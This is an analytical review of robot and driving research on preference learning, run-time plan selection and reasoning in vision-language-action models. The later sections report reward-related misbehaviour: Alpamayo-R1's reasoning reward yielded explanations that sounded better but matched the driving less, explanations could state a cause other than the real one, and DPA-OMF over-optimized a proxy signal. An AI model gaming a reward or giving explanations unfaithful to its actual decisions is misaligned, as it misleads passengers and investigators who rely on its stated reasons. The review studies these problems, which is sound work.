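The researchers say that RAPL needs 5 times less human preference data, comparing its 20 human rankings with the 100 that they labeled by hand. Tian's slides give a figure of "10x less human budget" without a calculation. That figure probably compares the 20 human rankings with the 200 synthetic ones that RAPL made from them. This comparison would hold only if a synthetic ranking is worth as much as a human one, and the researchers didn't test that with 200 human rankings.

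The figure of 5 has better support, but it depends on DPO needing all 100 human rankings. The researchers didn't run DPO directly on 20 or 50 of them. If 50 had worked as well as 100, the figure would be 2.5.

The slides also report scores twice as high on average as those of other methods with "same amount of human budget". The arithmetic is right, since RLHF with 20 rankings and the three methods at the bottom of the table average 0.29. But those three didn't learn from the user's rankings, so only RLHF is a fair comparison on budget.

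The researchers also don't report how many people's preferences the tests reflect. They refer only to "the end-user", who both ranks the videos and grades the results, and they don't say whether the grader knew which method had trained the robot. The tests show that RAPL can learn a clear-cut preference, but not how well it works when users disagree.

### Choosing among the robot's own plans

A user could state each of these preferences in a sentence. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced FOREWARN, a method that uses such sentences in place of rankings and leaves the policy unchanged. Yilin Wu of Carnegie Mellon, who also worked on the RAPL hardware paper, is the lead author, and Tian is the second author.

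The idea is that a policy trained by imitation can often do the right thing but doesn't do it reliably. In the cup task, half of the 100 demonstrations showed the arm grasping the handle and half showed it grasping the rim, so the policy learned both. FOREWARN picks between such behaviors each time the robot acts:

1. The policy proposes 100 plans, and a clustering algorithm reduces them to six representative ones.
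2. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen after given actions, predicts the outcome of each plan as a sequence of internal states.
3. A vision-language model, which normally takes images and text and writes text, receives these states in place of images and describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
4. The same model compares the six descriptions with the user's instruction and picks a plan for the arm to execute.

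Clustering helps keep unusual plans available. If one plan in ten is good, six random plans would include a good one only about 47% of the time, while 100 almost certainly would. Grouping similar plans from the larger set can then help keep the rare kind among the final six.

The researchers trained the world model on 300 recordings per task, including the policy's failures. They also wrote descriptions by hand of what happened in the recordings and used them to fine-tune the vision-language model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters. Its descriptions were correct 87% of the time for the cup and 75% for the bag. When the researchers removed the world model and fine-tuned Llama to work from the planned actions, accuracy fell to 37% and 36%. The general-purpose model GPT-4o reached 61% and 43%, even when given real images of the outcome.

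The researchers then tested the whole system on the cup, the bag and the fork, first with the original instructions and then with new ones that reversed the preferred behavior. In the new cup task, the handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to grasp the rim. In the new bag task, the user cared most about not dropping the bag, so squeezing the middle became the right choice.

| Success rate | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new | Bag, new | Fork, new |
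|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| FOREWARN | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Success classifier with world model | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Language model picks without describing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Language model without world model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

On the original instructions, a simple classifier that labeled predicted outcomes as successes or failures did exactly as well as FOREWARN, so the language model added no measurable benefit until the instructions changed. The classifier's performance then collapsed, which is unsurprising because it didn't take instructions as input and kept selecting what had been right under the original ones.

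The fairer comparison is with the language model that read the instruction and picked a plan without first describing the outcomes. It did no better than the original policy on the new instructions, which suggests that FOREWARN can respond to a new request because it describes the outcomes first.

The paper reports 20 trials for each rate, but its margins of error match those expected from 10 trials. With so few trials, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. FOREWARN's advantage over the original policy is still clear across the three original tasks, where the average rate rose from 0.2 to 0.73.

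### Choosing or retraining

If the handle becomes oily, a FOREWARN user only has to change the instruction, while a RAPL user would have to rank more videos and retrain the policy. But FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds for each decision, whereas a retrained policy runs at its normal speed and needs no further checking. FOREWARN also needs a world model and hand-written descriptions before it can start, which probably take more human work per task than 20 rankings.

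Neither method teaches the robot a new skill. FOREWARN can only pick from what the policy proposes, and RAPL's version of DPO learns from the policy's own attempts, so it mainly makes the policy's better behaviors more common. The two methods have similar scores on the three original tasks, but the experiments were separate and too small to show which method works better.

Both methods also replace some of a person's judgment with a substitute that is easier to obtain. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of scoring robot behavior in *No Free Checker* and found that the easier a score is to obtain, the less a high score reveals about how well the robot did the task. Through training, an error in RAPL's reward can become a lasting behavior, while an error in FOREWARN's assessment affects one decision, though one bad decision may be enough to crush the chips.

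Later work extends run-time choice to larger models. *Do What You Say* (2025), which Wu also led and Bajcsy co-wrote, applies it to vision-language-action models that write out a plan before acting, and picks the actions whose predicted outcome best fits that plan. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) takes its proposals from several general-purpose robot policies.

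FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even if all of them are bad. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), working without Tian, addressed this in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. They retested FOREWARN on a task where the arm had to put a cup in a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty". FOREWARN raised the success rate by 45% (apparently percentage points) when the instruction named the bin. When the instruction was ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin", the gain was only 15%, because the language model was overconfident about what the user meant.

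Their system adds the option "none of the above" and uses 80 labeled examples to set a probability cutoff, so that the options above it include the right one at least 85% of the time. Suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and the model gives the clean bin a probability of 0.5, the dirty bin 0.4 and "none of the above" 0.1. Both bins are above the cutoff, so the robot asks the user which to use. If only "none of the above" is above the cutoff, the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movements, and later learns from the corrections. The 85% guarantee holds only if the descriptions of the outcomes are accurate and new situations resemble the labeled examples.

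Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15%, and training on the corrections added about 15% more. In the cup task, the person had to intervene in about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when the person watched constantly and decided when to step in. Run-time choice and retraining work well together because the system retrains the policy only when it has no good plan to choose.

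## Driving: traffic models and reasoning models

A robot arm that isn't sure what its user wants can stop and ask, but a car merging into a roundabout has to predict what the other driver will do and leave a margin in case the prediction is wrong. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) made the size of that margin depend on how well the predictions fit the driver's recent behavior. The paper, co-written with Anca Dragan, was presented at ICRA in 2022.

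### A margin that depends on confidence

The margin is the set of situations from which the car might be unable to avoid a collision within the next two seconds, however well it steered. At the edge of this set, a safety controller takes over from the ordinary planner. The traditional calculation assumes that the other driver might do anything their vehicle is physically capable of, including swerving straight at the car. This keeps the car safe but often makes it give up a merge unnecessarily.

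Tian and colleagues instead ignore actions that the other driver is very unlikely to take. They model the driver as either a leader, who expects the car to make room, or a follower, who makes room for it. The probability of each possible path is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is how much the driver would gain from it in speed, comfort and safety, and $\beta$ is how closely the driver fits the model.

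Suppose a follower can yield or push ahead, and yielding is worth 1 more. If $\beta$ is 20, the probability of pushing ahead is about two in a billion, so the car stops guarding against it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, pushing ahead is nearly as likely as yielding, so the car has to allow for both. The car keeps updating its estimates of the driver's role and $\beta$. When a driver behaves unpredictably, the estimate of $\beta$ falls and the margin grows back toward its traditional size.

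In a simulated roundabout, the safety controller's override rate fell from 23.3 to 4.7 (apparently percentages of time steps) when the other driver followed the model. With a distracted driver who ignored the car, the rate barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.7, as it should. Neither version had a collision. When the researchers removed the confidence estimate, the car hit the distracted driver in 25% of runs. Each result comes from only 20 runs, so the true collision rate could be above 10% even where no collisions occurred.

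The researchers also replayed 200 recorded interactions between human drivers. The new margin flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the traditional one, but it still flagged some, because real drivers sometimes accept less room than even the smallest margin this method could produce.

### Ranking traffic without people

Tian's work expanded from one other driver to whole traffic scenes with *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025). The paper's method, DPA-OMF (Direct Preference Alignment from Occupancy Measure Matching Feedback), makes simulated traffic more realistic. Tian developed it at Waymo with Kratarth Goel.

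The traffic model receives one second of recorded traffic and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. Ten times a second, it picks one of 169 possible accelerations for each road user based on the scene and its earlier picks, much as a language model picks its next word. It is trained mainly by imitation learning on recorded traffic.

Ranking the results by hand would be slow. Tian and Goel had five people rank 500 pairs of simulations, which took 0.7 seconds per pair with one road user and 42.1 seconds with 80. They estimate that one person would need 633 days to rank all the pairs in their experiments. DPA-OMF uses the original recordings instead:

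1. For each recorded scene, the trained model generates 64 rollouts, which are different versions of the next eight seconds.
2. A formula measures how far each rollout is from what actually happened.
3. The 16 closest rollouts count as preferred and the 16 farthest as unpreferred, which gives 16 comparisons per scene. The 32 in the middle go unused.
4. Training makes the preferred rollouts more probable relative to the unpreferred ones.

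The distance is the optimal transport distance from RAPL, computed separately for each road user and added up. RAPL uses a person's rankings to learn which features to compare, but here the researchers chose the features and their weights by hand: collision status (weight 10), distance to the road boundary (5), clearance to other road users (2), control effort (1) and speed (1). Tian's simulated intersections of 2020 also used hand-picked weights.

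The last step uses contrastive preference learning, a close relative of DPO. It gives each rollout $\xi$ a score for how much more probable the updated model $\pi_\theta$ makes it than the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did:

$$s(\xi) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid a_{<t}, c)}$$

In this formula $c$ is the scene, $a_t$ is the set of accelerations at step $t$, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ can give later steps less weight. Training then minimizes

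$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(\xi^+)}}{e^{s(\xi^+)} + e^{s(\xi^-)}}\right]$$

over pairs of a preferred rollout $\xi^+$ and an unpreferred one $\xi^-$. At the start, the two models are identical, so both scores are 0, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the preferred score to 0.5 and lowers the other to −0.5, the fraction rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. (The paper has "max" in front of this loss, which would train the model toward the worse rollouts and is almost certainly a misprint.)

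### Does a small model match a large one?

Tian and Goel tested the method on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The challenge's realism score uses 32 rollouts from the model to estimate how probable the recorded traffic is. It combines separate scores for how road users move, how they interact and how well they keep to the map.

| Model | Parameters | Movement | Interaction | Map | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
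| Original model | 1M | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.721 |
| After DPA-OMF | 1M | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| BehaviorGPT | 3M | 0.433 | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.747 |
| Trajeglish | 35M | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 | 0.721 |
| SMART | 102M | 0.479 | 0.806 | 0.864 | 0.761 |

DPA-OMF raised the realism score by 0.018, closing a little under half of the original model's gap to SMART. Nearly all of the gain came from keeping to the map, where the small model now scores about the same as SMART, while its movement score didn't improve.

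The abstract calls the result "comparable to state-of-the-art large imitation-based models". These figures don't support that, because the model still scored below BehaviorGPT, which has only three times as many parameters. In an appendix, Tian and Goel acknowledge that the model trails some of the best models and attribute this to the size and design of the original model. They expect larger models to benefit from the method too, but didn't test this.

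Trajeglish, with 35 million parameters, is the only larger model that DPA-OMF beats in the table, but its row contains an error. Its three sub-scores are identical to DPA-OMF's, yet its total is lower. Weights of about 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35 on the sub-scores reproduce every other total to within about 0.002 and would give Trajeglish 0.740. Either the sub-scores or the total must be wrong, so the row is not evidence that DPA-OMF beats Trajeglish.

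Comparisons with other ways of adjusting the same small model are stronger evidence for the method. Ranking rollouts by their average distance in meters from the recorded positions lowered realism to 0.714. Training on the closest rollouts gave 0.723, partly because it also made the bad rollouts more probable.

A common shortcut, which treats the recording as preferred and everything the model generates as unpreferred, scored 0.720. The model already assigned much higher probability to the recordings than to its own rollouts, so these comparisons did little to help it distinguish better rollouts from worse ones. Tian and Goel also trained a classifier to tell recordings from rollouts, and it relied heavily on smoothness. The classifier gave a human-like scene with slightly zigzagging paths a 19% chance of being preferred, and gave a smooth scene with vehicles stuck on the road an 88% chance.

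### Why a few rankings made things worse

With only half a comparison per scene on average, DPA-OMF made the traffic less realistic. Tian and Goel attribute this to over-optimization, in which a model fits an incomplete signal more closely but gets worse at what the signal is meant to measure. They measured how far each updated model had drifted from the original and found that, for the same amount of drift, models trained on more comparisons were more realistic. Even with plenty of data, realism eventually fell as drift increased.

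This probably happens because any two rollouts differ in many ways at once. The better one may avoid a collision but also happen to have slower traffic, and training can reduce the loss by slowing traffic everywhere. These incidental differences tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but they can dominate in a small set.

### A recording is not a judgment

DPA-OMF's preference rankings are based on how close each rollout is to one recorded drive, not on anyone's opinion of the rollouts. If the recorded driver went straight, a rollout in which the same car safely turns left may rank low, even though a person might find both equally realistic. Tian and Goel acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't always mean people would prefer the rollout, and that whether it does depends heavily on the features. When they used only the comfort feature, realism fell to 0.705.

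Tian and Goel checked the distance against the realism score and found the two closely related. But the realism score uses the same features as the distance, so the check is partly circular. The five people who ranked 500 pairs could have provided a more independent check, but Tian and Goel report only how long the ranking took, not how often people agreed with the formula.

This matters less for a traffic simulator than for a self-driving car. Simulated drivers should behave like real ones, even when real ones drive badly, so matching recordings closely is a reasonable goal. A self-driving car trained the same way would also learn to copy bad driving.

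A separate version in Tian's slides does use people's judgments. It learns the features from 5,000 preference rankings, as RAPL does, and the claim of matching a model 100 times larger is about this version. The slides plot its realism on a chart without giving a number, so the claim can't be checked against the 0.739 above. At the speeds Tian and Goel measured, 5,000 paired rankings would take about 7 hours for scenes with 10 road users and 58 hours for scenes with 80, which is far more practical than 633 days.

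### Rewarding a car's reasoning

Tian's later driving work is about the car's own decisions. In 2024 he led TOKEN, which gave a language model information about individual objects in the scene to help it plan in rare situations. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and produces a path for about the next six seconds.

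The model first learned to write these explanations by imitating 700,000 labeled video segments. Language models wrote most of the labels, and people wrote or checked roughly a tenth. After this training, the explanations sometimes mentioned things that weren't there or missed things that were, and the car didn't always do what the text described. In one example, the text described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but in the planned path it stopped halfway and didn't start again.

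The researchers addressed this with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several explanations and paths, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. The score has three parts:

- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model compares the explanation with a reference explanation and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Agreement with the action.** Simple rules convert the path into basic maneuvers such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". The path earns 1 if these match what the text describes, in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
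- **Quality of the path.** The model loses points for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

The researchers added these rewards one at a time to a version with 0.5 billion parameters. Path error here is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
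| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + agreement reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations improved their grade but made them agree less with the driving. The training made the model sound more sensible without making it act on what it wrote. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving fixed the mismatch and also improved the path. The reasoning grade is weaker evidence than the path error because the same kind of critic supplied both the reward and the grade.

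Learning to write explanations improved the driving even before reinforcement learning. In difficult scenarios, the best of six predicted paths was off by 0.868 meters on average, compared with 0.994 for a model trained only on paths. The car left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenarios, down from 17%. The abstract also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but the rate fell only from 4% to 3%, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used the model to drive a test car on city streets.

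Tian was one of 20 core contributors to the project, which Yan Wang and Wenjie Luo led. According to the paper's appendix, he and two colleagues built the reinforcement learning infrastructure. He is also listed first among the six people who designed the post-training strategy and carried out the reinforcement learning, so the rewards described above are partly his work. The appendix doesn't list him among those who built the labeled dataset or the model's vision and action components.

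People contribute to these rewards through the recorded driving and some of the reference explanations, not by ranking the car's behavior. The rest comes from a model and a set of rules.

### Reasoning without words

Writing the explanation took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needed for each decision. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025, with Tian as fourth author) replaced the text with lists of numbers. The paper's model, LCDrive, proposes one second of driving, predicts where nearby road users will be, and continues for five steps. It does this twice before choosing a path.

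LCDrive's average path error was 1.626 meters, compared with 1.650 for a model that reasoned in text and 1.762 for one that didn't reason. The researchers write that LCDrive beat the text model in every type of scenario, but in their table the text model did better in 9 of the 15 types. LCDrive's overall lead comes largely from ordinary driving, which made up 30% of the test.

Each model also had a training advantage in the comparison. The text model had trained on over 100 times as much driving data, while only LCDrive had reinforcement learning on this dataset. Before reinforcement learning, LCDrive's error was slightly higher than the text model's. The results show that useful reasoning doesn't have to be in words, but not that numbers work better. LCDrive's numbers are also hard to turn back into something a person can read.

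Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, tested whether a model needs to read its reasoning at all. Tian is fifth of 11 authors. They trained three versions of the same design:

- **No Reasoning** never learns to write explanations.
- **Explicit Reasoning** writes an explanation, and the part of the model that produces actions reads it.
- **TacitVLA** learns to write the same explanations, but the part that produces actions can't read the current one.

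Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA trained on the same data in the same order, so any difference between them should come from reading the text. In driving, TacitVLA doesn't need to write the explanation at all. These are the results from 441 simulated driving scenes:

| | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| At-fault collisions | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
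| Leaving the road | 9.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Kilometers per infraction | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Time per decision | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |

TacitVLA matched Explicit Reasoning's overall score in less than half the time. The abstract's larger speedup of 3.4 times comes from simulated robot arm tasks. A model generates its reasoning text from the same images and other inputs it already uses to choose an action, so reading the text adds computation but no new information. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to write explanations, which improves how the model represents the scene.

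TacitVLA matches Explicit Reasoning less convincingly on safety. It drove no farther between infractions than the version without reasoning, and its at-fault collision rate was closer to that version's than to Explicit Reasoning's. The differences are small and come from three runs per scene, but they leave open whether reading the text helps a car avoid accidents.

### What the text explains

Lu and colleagues suggest that TacitVLA could generate text while driving to help people interpret the car's behavior, but they leave that to future work. This text couldn't affect the current action, so if someone replaced "slow down for the pedestrian" with "speed up", the car would follow the same path. The text might still be informative because it would come from the same internal representation of the scene as the action. A mention of a pedestrian would suggest that the model had detected one,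 but it would be weaker evidence that the pedestrian was why the car slowed down.

In Alpamayo-R1, the part that produces the path takes the reasoning text as input, so the text can affect the driving. TacitVLA's results don't show that the text has no effect there, since a model trained to use its explanations may come to depend on them. But they weaken one argument for believing the explanations, which is that if reasoning improves a car's driving, the car is probably acting on its reasoning. TacitVLA got much of the same improvement without using the text to produce the path.

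Alpamayo-R1's agreement reward checks whether the car does what the text describes, but not whether it does so for the stated reason. If the model wrote "slowing for the pedestrian" but actually slowed for a parked van, it would still receive the full agreement reward. The reasoning reward compares the stated cause with a reference explanation, not with what caused the model's decision. Agreement may be enough for a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next, but an engineer investigating a crash needs the actual cause. One way to look for it would be to edit the explanation before the model produces a path and see whether the path changes.

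Text clearly affects actions when a model uses it as memory. In some of the robot arm tasks, TacitVLA keeps a written list of the steps it has attempted and reads the earlier entries before acting. In a task that required pressing a button a set number of times, it succeeded in 74% of attempts, compared with 8% for the version that had neither the list nor training on reasoning. The current images don't show how many presses the robot has made, so the list supplies that information.
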